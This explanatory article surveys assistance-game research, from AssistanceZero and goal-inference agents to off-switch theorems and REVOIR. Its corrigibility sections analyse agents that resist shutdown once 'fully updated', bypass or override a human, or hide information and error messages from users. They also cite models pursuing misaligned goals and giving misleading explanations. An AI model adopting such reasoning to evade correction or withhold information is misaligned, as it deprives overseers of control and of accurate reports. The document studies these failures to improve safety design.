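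In 1,000 test games, the simulated person alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 place and break actions. With the basic PPO assistant, which built none of the house, the figures were 71.6% and 203. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house. Another variant did so much damage that its net contribution was −14.4%.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the reward. The assistant shares its reward with the person, so its score also changes with actions it didn't take. Even a sensible guess about a hidden house is sometimes wrong and loses a point. Games last up to 1,500 steps, which makes it even harder to tell which action earned which reward. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so PPO learns to do very little.

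Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself reduced the noise, and the best PPO assistant used this reward. But the setup is then no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Four outputs and a tree search

AssistanceZero separates guessing a person's goal from acting on that guess. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, so it has to know what state and reward will follow each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on what they want, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

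Its network carries a memory from step to step and reads the history of the game. It has four outputs, known as heads:

- the policy head, which gives a probability for each action that the assistant might take;
- the value head, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- the goal head, which gives each cell's distribution over block types in the finished house;
- the human-action head, which gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

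Before acting, the assistant runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulated continuations of the game. Each simulation works as follows:

1. From the current history h, the search takes the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, N is how often the search has tried it, ΣN is the total number of tries at this point, π comes from the policy head and c is a constant. This favours actions that have done well so far, and also promising ones that the search has rarely tried.
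2. It draws a human action at random from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It works out the new state from the rules of the game, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's distribution.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it hasn't visited before, and runs the network there.
5. It adds the rewards along the path to the value head's estimate, and uses the total to update Q for every action on the way.

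After 100 simulations, the assistant usually takes one of the actions that the search tried most often. The simulated human actions become part of the history, so the goal head's predictions change along each branch. The search can therefore rate waiting to see what the person does next above placing a block now. The simulations work out the same value of information that the off-switch game calculates with a formula.

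Training alternates between playing and learning for 500 rounds. In each round, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, which adds up to about 8 million steps over the whole of training. The value head learns from the rewards that followed, the goal head from the true house, the human-action head from what the simulated person did, and the policy head from the search's choices. The goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so training also penalises it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. The assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18% without this penalty, and to zero without the memory.

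With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. Together they completed 79.8% of it, and the person took 158 actions instead of 200.

### Which simulated person to train with

All of this depends on the user model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained to build by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, and chose nearly optimal actions. Three imitated human players, using recordings of only 18 games by five people. One of these learned from games in which the person built alone, one from games with a human helper, and one from both. The last three each combined one of the imitators with a tree search, so that they acted like people but also planned how to complete the house.

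The table shows results for the reward-driven models and for the imitators trained on all 18 games. Prediction error is the cross-entropy for people building alone, and lower is better.

| User model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
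| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The nearly optimal models built too fast and predicted people's actions very poorly. Pure imitation predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Imitation with planning came close to real people in both its building speed and its predictions. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models, the assistants trained with imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained with the nearly optimal models did worst.

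This fits poorly with the early theory, which usually assumed that people choose rationally or make random errors around the rational choice. It is encouraging, though, that a usable model of people in this game needed only 18 recordings and a planner. Conversation is much more varied than placing blocks, so a model of people talking would presumably need a lot more data.

### Results in simulation and with people

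To compare AssistanceZero with the usual way of making assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft counterparts of two stages of language-model training. For pretraining, they generated 10,000 games with the simulated person, removed the goal information, and trained a network to predict the next action. Like autocomplete, the network acts when it can predict the person's next action with high confidence. They then fine-tuned it to imitate an expert human helper, trying 540 combinations of settings to find the best. All the assistants then worked with the simulated person who imitates and plans.

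| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the person about 65 actions, more than a quarter of the work, while the assistants trained by imitation saved four or five. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice with a reward. That difference partly reflects an advantage of assistance games, which let an agent practise without an expert to copy. But companies also train language models by reinforcement learning, so a closer comparison would let the pretrained network practise too.

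Sixteen people then tested the assistants in Minecraft itself. Each built the same house once for practice, then once alone, once with the fine-tuned imitator, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human. The order of the last four varied between participants, who were not told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

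Laidlaw and colleagues published videos of the assistant helping people build. In one, the person outlines a foundation and the assistant starts digging inside the outline. In another, it continues a roof while the person works elsewhere. In a third, the assistant has built the walls one block too high, and when the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it helps remove the rest. This last behaviour, which nobody programmed in, is close to what Russell hoped for, because the assistant treats a correction as evidence about the whole plan.

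### What the Minecraft result says about competitiveness

AssistanceZero is itself a learned system, though parts of it are engineered. Its developers designed the game, the four outputs and the search, but they wrote no rules about roofs or foundations, and the system gained its skill through practice. Even the user model comes from data, whereas a handwritten one would be open to Sutton's argument.

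When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action, the assistant was just as helpful. So the explicit calculation with probabilities mattered in training but was unnecessary afterwards. An assistant that ran this way would use less compute, but it would have no identifiable step at which it weighs its uncertainty before acting.

The experiments included no large language model, so they don't show how such an agent would compare with the assistants people use today. They also lacked a full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally compares single responses, and that in Minecraft a rater would have to decide whether stepping left was more useful than stepping up. This is reasonable, but it means that their agent outperformed only agents trained with the early stages of the usual recipe.

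The task also suits the method. The rules of the game are known exactly, so the search can calculate what each action will do. During training the program has the finished house, so it can score every block. A letter to a landlord or a business plan would be much harder to score. The game also has no way to send messages, so the assistant had to infer what the person wanted from their actions. This ruled out a language model's main advantage, which is that people can tell it what they want.

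The assistant seems to need little computing power to run. With 20 simulations per move, it kept up with the game on an old consumer graphics card. Preparing it for each new kind of work would take more resources, because that requires a fast simulator, a large collection of goals, a scoring rule and a believable model of the user. For general-purpose assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using language models to simulate the user and do the scoring, but they did not test this.

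### Inferring goals with language models

Other researchers have started from a language model and built the goal inference around it. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They see two obstacles in the standard mathematics, which assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed and that the designers can list the possible preferences in advance. But somebody planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", then want a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that one guest can't have dairy.

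Their version replaces the single hidden θ with a set of goals in plain English that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. Exact inference over such goals is intractable, so their agent, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the dialogue, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. It then passes the best to another language model, which acts or asks a question.

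In one version of the ranking, a language model compares sets of goals two at a time, as in a tournament, and judges which is more likely. A clear win adds two points to the winning set's win score, α, and two to the losing set's loss score, β. A set's estimated strength is α/(α + β), and the uncertainty of the estimate shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A set with three clear wins and one clear loss has a strength of 6/8, or 0.75. A set with twelve clear wins and four clear losses has the same strength, but the variance is about a quarter as large, so the agent can act on it with more confidence. However, the scores reflect the language model's judgments, and more comparisons don't make them accurate if the model is wrong about what the user wants. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal.

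In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament always found the right answer when it was among 20 candidates, while a model asked directly found it 56 to 63% of the time. When the agent had to come up with the candidates itself, the tournament got 33%, slightly worse than the 37% from a model that simply read the full question. The difficulty was therefore in thinking of the right answer rather than ranking candidates. In the terms of the original theory, this is a prior that leaves out what the person wants.

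In grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked only from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per turn. This comparison favors GOOD because it uses the best of several versions. Language models simulated the users and judged most of the results, although human judges ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

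*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), from a rival team, reports a less favourable result for GOOD. It compared several methods over 967 combinations of simulated preferences without giving the robot a list of possible goals. GOOD's best guess was correct 56.7% of the time, against 56.4% for small language models with no Bayesian layer, and it made slightly more mistakes per interaction (13.4 against 13.1). So keeping an explicit list of goals doesn't guarantee better help. A larger language model made fewer mistakes (11.4) but guessed the goal correctly only 45% of the time. The team's own system, BALI, which learns from both actions and language, improved on the small models on both measures.

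In the same comparison, GOOD first guessed correctly about 24% of the way through the interaction, but was still making wrong guesses at 60%. *MindZero* (2026), which trains a model to infer goals in a small construction game, notes that a late guess leaves the assistant little to help with, while an early wrong guess can waste a lot of work if the assistant starts building the wrong thing.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not inferring goals. In robotics, several methods adjust a person's commands directly towards what an expert would do. According to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), these methods improve individual movements but can't plan a series of subtasks, and they may struggle with tasks outside their training. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues train a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes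 they want, without working out what those changes are. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong baseline, and it made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline. Their co-author Anca Dragan helped define assistance games in 2016 and build AssistanceZero. Her involvement suggests that even people close to the original idea don't think an agent always needs an explicit model of preferences to be helpful.

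### How far from a product?

In his 2024 talk, Russell called the early Minecraft work "quite exciting" but said that his side had no replacement for ChatGPT. In his view, researchers still needed to understand how real people depart from rationality, how to stop a machine from satisfying preferences by manipulating them, and what happens when many people and many machines take part at once. AssistanceZero made progress on the first problem in one game, but its task, with one builder and a fixed blueprint, doesn't test the other two.

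By November 2026 his description had not changed much. In the interview with ERR he said that a framework in which AI is never entirely certain of its objective could stop chatbots from telling users what they want to hear. More than two years after the talk, he was still describing a remedy that somebody could develop, while the chatbots it would have to replace had improved enormously.

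## Would a trained network keep the guarantees of the design?

The off-switch result is a theorem about an agent that compares the expected value of acting, stopping and waiting. A large network trained to solve an assistance game would perform whatever calculation the training produced, which might not be that comparison. AssistanceZero with its search switched off is a small example, and if it waits for the user, the theorem doesn't explain why.

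### Shah's argument about learned programs

Rohin Shah thought highly of assistance games as a framework but chose not to work on them, mainly because he expected powerful AI to come from scaled-up deep learning. In his account, training a network is a search through many possible programs for one that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program found rather than in the search. That program must itself hold uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them; it isn't enough for designers to have an assistance game in mind when they write the training procedure. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave alike on those inputs, and only some of them reason this way. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't establish that the program has the uncertainty on which the off-switch result depends.

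Suppose an email assistant is trained on cases in which every serious mistake involved deleting something. A program that estimates how much the user would mind a mistake, and asks when it is unsure, gets the same score on these cases as a program that asks before every deletion. Then a user tells the assistant to send the salary file to "the team", and it isn't clear which team. The first program asks before sending the file, but the second sends it without asking because nothing is being deleted.

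The number of such programs can be enormous. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, which makes 1,024 possible situations, and training covers 1,000 of them. A rule that assigns "act" or "ask" to every situation can assign either to the remaining 24, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, fit the training data perfectly. This count exaggerates the problem, because training tends to favour simple rules, and weighing uncertainty may be simpler than following many special cases. But that tendency doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to weigh uncertainty.

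Shah would have been keen on assistance games if he had expected AI to run on explicit planning or search, and Russell thinks it still might. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero is an old-fashioned tree-search player. Yudkowsky granted that such systems appear to pursue clear goals in artificial worlds with exact rules, but said nobody knows how to point one at things in the outside world, such as actual paperclips rather than a webcam picture of them. AssistanceZero doesn't settle this, because its world was artificial and its training program could score it against the finished house.

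### Telling the programs apart

Scores in training can't show which program a company has, but a calibration test based on the off-switch game might. Testers would give the assistant decisions with known odds and a human of known reliability, then find the point at which it stops asking. If the assistant weighs its uncertainty, it should tolerate less human error before it stops asking when the action is more likely to be good. A habit of asking before deletions would not shift in this way. The test is weakest when the assistant is told the odds outright, since a network could learn to do the calculation when given numbers and follow habits otherwise. A better version would let the assistant infer the odds from ordinary work.

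Testing outside the training conditions would also expose some habits. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions, and that the gap grows as systems become more capable. He cites a 2025 study in which frontier models that could act on their own pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested. He also describes how a test can stop measuring what it was meant to. An assistant trained to be "transparent" may learn to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing, and a test written before anyone distinguished such explanations from accurate ones would pass it.

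Such tests can only put a probable upper limit on the failure rate. If 3,000 test cases produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An assistant that makes a million such decisions a day could still fail hundreds of times. This estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble future use, which is in doubt.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, addresses Shah's point most directly because it examines the program itself. Researchers could look for an internal quantity that works like a belief about the user's wishes. It should change with the evidence, and altering it should make the assistant ask questions more or less often. Even a network with such a belief might ignore it in some situations. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, a discussion thread, one contributor rejects the view that interpretability couldn't possibly scale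 to powerful AI, but that is an opinion about what the research could achieve.

No checker can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. Nayebi (2025) proves this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by taking any computer program and building an agent that does something catastrophic if the program eventually stops, and otherwise idles. A checker that worked on every agent could then tell whether any program ever stops, which no program can do. The proof covers arbitrary agents over unlimited time, so it doesn't rule out verifying one particular network. Nayebi also shows that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and considers this enough for safety tests of today's usual length. Those tests run for thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while agents that work for hours run for far more.

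With all these methods, a developer could probably collect good evidence that a network defers for roughly the right reasons in everyday use. The developer would have the least evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, where people would most want the theorem's guarantee.

### An agent with the wrong beliefs

The theorem would still apply to an agent with an explicit prior and planner, but it relies on assumptions. Its usefulness depends on what happens when those assumptions fail.

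Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a programming slip. A person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action always earns 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. When θ is 1, the faulty agent thinks the risky action is worth 54 and takes it, whatever the person says. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected total is

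0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. The agent may have learned θ correctly and still be wrong about what θ implies. In this game, the expected total is negative when the probability of the slip exceeds about 6%. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. With a 10% chance of the slip, that strategy earns 0.9.

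Hard-coding works only as long as the agent can't avoid the point where the switch operates. If it can, the faulty agent does so and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even an agent without the fault shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the agent would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, but then even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make the agent avoid it.

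Carey points out that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and reward function being correct. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. He also wants the system to have no incentive to remove the module, which is harder to arrange. A developer could put a similar override around a language model, so customers wouldn't need a preference-uncertain agent to get one.

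Checking the agent's predictions before trusting it doesn't catch every error either. One proposal has the agent follow orders for a while and take over only if it has predicted them accurately. Carey imagines an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. Its predictions of the person's choices appear perfectly accurate, so it takes over and performs the bad action every time.

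Later work lists what a proof needs. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to if four conditions hold:

- the agent can tell the person's values from what it has observed;
- it is able to bring about the shutdown;
- the person never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better;
- the agent knows everything that the person has observed.

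These conditions are sufficient, and weaker ones might be too. But the first is hard to meet for a design that starts out uncertain about those values.

### Fully updated deference

An agent's willingness to be switched off may also be temporary, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates it with an agent that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the agent starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to switch it off, which the agent takes as strong evidence that people don't want them. If it picks one of the other two products, it has an even chance of being right, and if it splits production between them, it gets half the value for certain. Being switched off is better than either option if people would achieve more than half of that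 value without the agent.

But the agent could also resist shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then pursue that goal in full. It expects this to achieve nearly all the possible value, so being switched off no longer looks best. Yudkowsky stresses that the agent needn't become certain. It stops studying people when it no longer expects learning more to be worth the effort. Because it can foresee this point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

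If one of the three theories is true, people end up with what they wanted. But they may want something else, such as a flourishing civilisation, and no amount of evidence can lead the agent to a theory its prior left out.

Russell thinks the argument misunderstands the proposal. An agent could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also says that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other. If the agent isn't sure that people would allow that action, it should ask, and if the action really is harmless, he sees no problem. He adds that if the agent's preferences end up so close to the truth that people get 99.9% of the possible value, people are probably still far better off than they would be on their own.

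The last reply assumes that a small error in the agent's preferences causes a small loss, but the size of the loss depends on how the things people care about combine. An agent's preferences might leave out one of ten such things. If the ten contribute equally and add up, ruining the missing one destroys 10% of the total value. If they multiply, so that a life without freedom is worth nothing however comfortable it is, ruining the missing one destroys all of it. Yudkowsky expects losses of the second kind. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to write would produce preferences so far from human values that maximising them would destroy everything people care about. He adds that a perfect rule would produce an agent that people never needed to correct, but that this agent still wouldn't let them correct it.

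Shah was closer to Russell on this question. He argued that a well-specified agent with nothing left to learn should already know that people don't want to be killed, and that its refusal to switch off might be no worse than a parent's refusal to obey a furious toddler. He also argued that such an agent would be patient. If it had a billion years, spending a thousand of them on a single fact about human preferences would use a millionth of its time, which is worthwhile if the fact has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. He thought the objection has force only if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior, which he called quite a strong claim.

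He conceded that the margin for error might be narrow, since a slightly wrong user model could lead to a slightly wrong reward, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He wasn't sure how easily this would happen, because people can tell the agent that certain outcomes would be terrible. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests a prior that starts with simple hypotheses and expands as they fail to explain the evidence. Shah thought this could work in principle, but noted that it may take too much computation and that people's preferences change over time.

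An expanding prior would also partly answer Spizzirri, who considers assistance games insufficient. He objects to any specification of values that has stopped updating. An assistance-game agent keeps updating its estimate of θ, but it always assumes that human values take the form of a utility function. Spizzirri thinks this is false because some values have no common measure. He may be right, but an approximation can be wrong in principle and still good enough to act on. He also accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor.

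Perfect obedience may be the wrong standard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request can vary. It also drops the usual rule that an agent must never encourage people to shut it down. Perhaps an agent should do so if it discovers that it is about to cause a catastrophe.

### When the machine knows more than the user

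In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that the machine then sometimes has good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. In the main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

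| User's system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most they can achieve without communicating, so always waiting loses over 40% of that value. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could run the code only where it works, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

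Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. The machine can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, and it never needs to defer if the human can communicate everything. Between these extremes the effects are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number makes a better plan possible and raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but under that plan the assistant asks about only one type of code instead of both. In another case, giving the machine one more message to send changes its behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. The results assume, as the original game did, that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one decision.

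This matters for competitiveness because a more capable assistant will usually know more than its user about code, law or medicine. In these games, an agent that has observed everything its user has observed has no reason to defer. The switch stays useful only if the user still knows some things better than the agent does, and for most people those will mainly be their own preferences.

An assistant with private information can also have a reason to limit what its user sees, even if it fully shares the user's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three such incentives. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the computer. If the assistant has no other way to tell the user, it does best to hide the versions that won't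 work. A user who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

In a more troubling case, a user is choosing between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, because the user's choice will then reveal a preference the assistant needs for later jobs. The remaining incentive comes from human error. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary says only which command is better. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error in which mistakes are more likely the closer the options are in value. With their settings, the summary yields about 3.93 on average and the manual about 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual.

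The first two incentives disappear when both sides can communicate freely, but Emmons and colleagues warn that real communication takes time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other. One of their results also favours the design. When a software installation may have failed unnoticed, the best assistant switches error logging back on, whereas earlier research had found that RLHF can reward hiding error messages. Russell co-wrote both this paper and the one on private information, so some of the most precise limits on his proposal come from his own group.

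### Deference without uncertainty

Nayebi instead gets deference by giving his agent five separate scores, in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait, so in the file-deletion game this agent waits whatever the odds. Nayebi's version of the game also lets the assistant send messages, so a truthful assistant could name the code type and reach the average of 2.

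Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, such an agent defers however information is divided between it and the human. This removes the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found. If developers learn the five scores from data, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the scores and in the planning. However, an agent can be perfectly correctable and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human shuts the agent down whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping.

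The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. The multi-step theorem requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, the discount factor. The margins and that quantity depend on the same weights, and together the inequalities imply that γ must be below 1/11. A reward one step away then counts for less than an eleventh as much as an immediate one, so the theorem covers only agents that plan very little. With γ at 0.05, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 21 times as high for two steps as for one, and 421 times as high for three, though an actual agent might fail far less often.

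Nayebi says the remaining challenge is the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the scores accurately. But Shah's argument applies here too, because a network that scores truthfulness well on its training data may have learned to score something else that usually accompanies it. The separate scores do at least give testers something definite to check, which a single reward doesn't.

### How much of the problem do assistance games solve?

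In an online exchange with Shah, one critic estimated that CIRL contributes less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work needed to align AI with human values. Shah compared it to discovering the rocket equation on the way to reaching the Moon, which he said should excite people even though 99% of the problem, building the rocket, remains. The critic replied that the rocket equation accounts for much more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, and that the tone of *Human Compatible* is far more confident than even a 5% contribution would justify. Shah answered that the book openly lists many unsolved problems, and that Russell wrote it for a general audience that doesn't expect a "probably" in every sentence.

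These percentages are hard to interpret, and Shah said he didn't know how the critic separated conceptual work from the rest. Another participant complained more specifically that nearly all the difficulty is in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value, and that the framework moves this difficulty into one small component that researchers then ignore. Shah agreed that this was a known problem. He said it had received little work because few people study assistance games and the work is hard to do in academia. The complaint fits the evidence well. Carey's sign error, Yudkowsky's missing theory and the uncorrectable block-stacking robot all involve a mistake in the prior, the reward function or the user model, and better planning would not fix any of them.

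Shah gave about a 50% chance that a serious attempt to make assistance games work would be doomed by an objection of this kind, one that applies however AI is built. If there were no other objections, he said, the field should obviously try at those odds. The odds are good for a research programme, but someone choosing between two finished products would have less reason to accept the weaker one for the sake of the theorem, at least until its maker could show that the prior and the user model fit real users.

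## Can uncertainty about the user be added to a language model at run time?

A developer who can't verify how a trained language model handles uncertainty could leave the model unchanged and track the uncertainty in software around it. The software calls the model for judgments, such as what the user might mean or how good a draft answer is, and then calculates whether to ask a question or act. The most direct attempt so far is REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

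### A conversation as an assistance game

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the assistance game to conversation. The state consists of the outside world and everything said so far. The user speaks first, then the user and the assistant take turns sending a message or acting on the world. The hidden preference θ becomes an intent written in plain language, such as "the user is asking about the 1947 film". The shared reward is how well the result satisfies the intent, minus a penalty for the questions the user has to read, the replies they have to write and the wrong actions they have to put up with.

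In one version, the conversation ends with the assistant's first answer, while in the other the user can accept that answer or correct it. Most earlier work on clarifying questions ignored the second version. But a correction also provides information about what the user wants, so an assistant that expects one has less reason to ask a question first.

As in AssistanceZero, the designers fix a user model. Even then, nobody can solve the game exactly when intents can be any sentence, so REVOIR approximates. In its question-answering form, each turn goes as follows:

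1. The language model proposes up to five intents, keeping or dropping earlier ones.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation. The software scales the ratings into weights that sum to one, and these serve as the belief.
3. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would satisfy a user with each intent. The weighted average, minus costs, is the value of acting.
4. It proposes five questions. For each question and each intent, it role-plays a user with that intent and writes a reply. It then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average, minus the costs of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
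5. REVOIR asks its best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the belief about which film they mean gives a weight of 0.7 to the 1947 original, with Edmund Gwenn, and 0.3 to the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. Naming the right actor scores 1 and naming the wrong one scores 0. Asking the user which film they mean and getting a reply subtracts 0.1 from the score.

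- Answering "Gwenn" at once is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
- Asking which film the user means is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

REVOIR therefore asks first, and would do so whenever its probability for the likeliest film was below 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and each correction also subtracts 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97, so REVOIR answers first. If the assistant were buying the film instead of naming an actor, a wrong purchase might do harm worth 0.5. The value of acting at once would then drop to 0.97 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.82, and asking would be better again.

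The belief is 0.7 in all three cases. A rule that asks whenever confidence is below some threshold would treat them alike.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each possible intent. Language models played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The main baseline was ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought and then chooses an action, in this case asking the user a question or answering.

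With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every ReAct variant when the first answer was final. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's main advantage was that it could score about as well as ReAct with about half as many questions. With the tightest limit on message length, REVOIR scored 0.537 and asked 1.9 questions on average, while ReAct scored 0.541 and asked 3.8. With the loosest limit, REVOIR scored 0.553 but asked 5.6 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it asked no questions, and 0.619 when it saw the reference answer and only had to reword it.

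Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a variant that gives questions credit for reducing uncertainty, whether or not they improve the answer. On the loosest budget, it asked more questions than REVOIR but did worse, scoring 0.536 with 9.1 questions.

When the simulated user could make corrections, REVOIR behaved much as expected from the film example. On the loosest budget, its questions and the user's corrections totaled 3.9, compared with 5.6 questions when the first answer was final. The total fell at six of the seven budgets, whereas it rose for every other interactive method tested on this model.

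### Results on household tasks

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation of a kitchen with over 230 objects. A robot makes breakfast for one of 16 personas with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Familiar personas | New personas | Questions |
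|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Sees the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The examples are the true preference profiles of the familiar personas, so the column for new personas better indicates how REVOIR would perform with an unfamiliar user.

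REVOIR's performance seems to depend at least as much on how it represents its belief about the user's preferences as on its decision rule. The table shows the best version, which keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, much as AssistanceZero does for each cell of the house. Other versions used the same rule but weighed whole preference profiles against one another. Without examples, they satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct.

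The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 in this test, so REVOIR stopped after two because it calculated almost no benefit from a third. The model that was given the preferences did nearly ten points better on new personas, which suggests that REVOIR may have stopped too soon. But the model that always asked did worse than REVOIR after asking 22 questions, so extra answers don't help much unless the planner uses them well.

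### Does more reasoning lead to more asking?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five settings for how much the model reasons before it replies. Correctness did not improve steadily with more reasoning, and above the low setting the model asked for very little clarification. They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking what the user meant.

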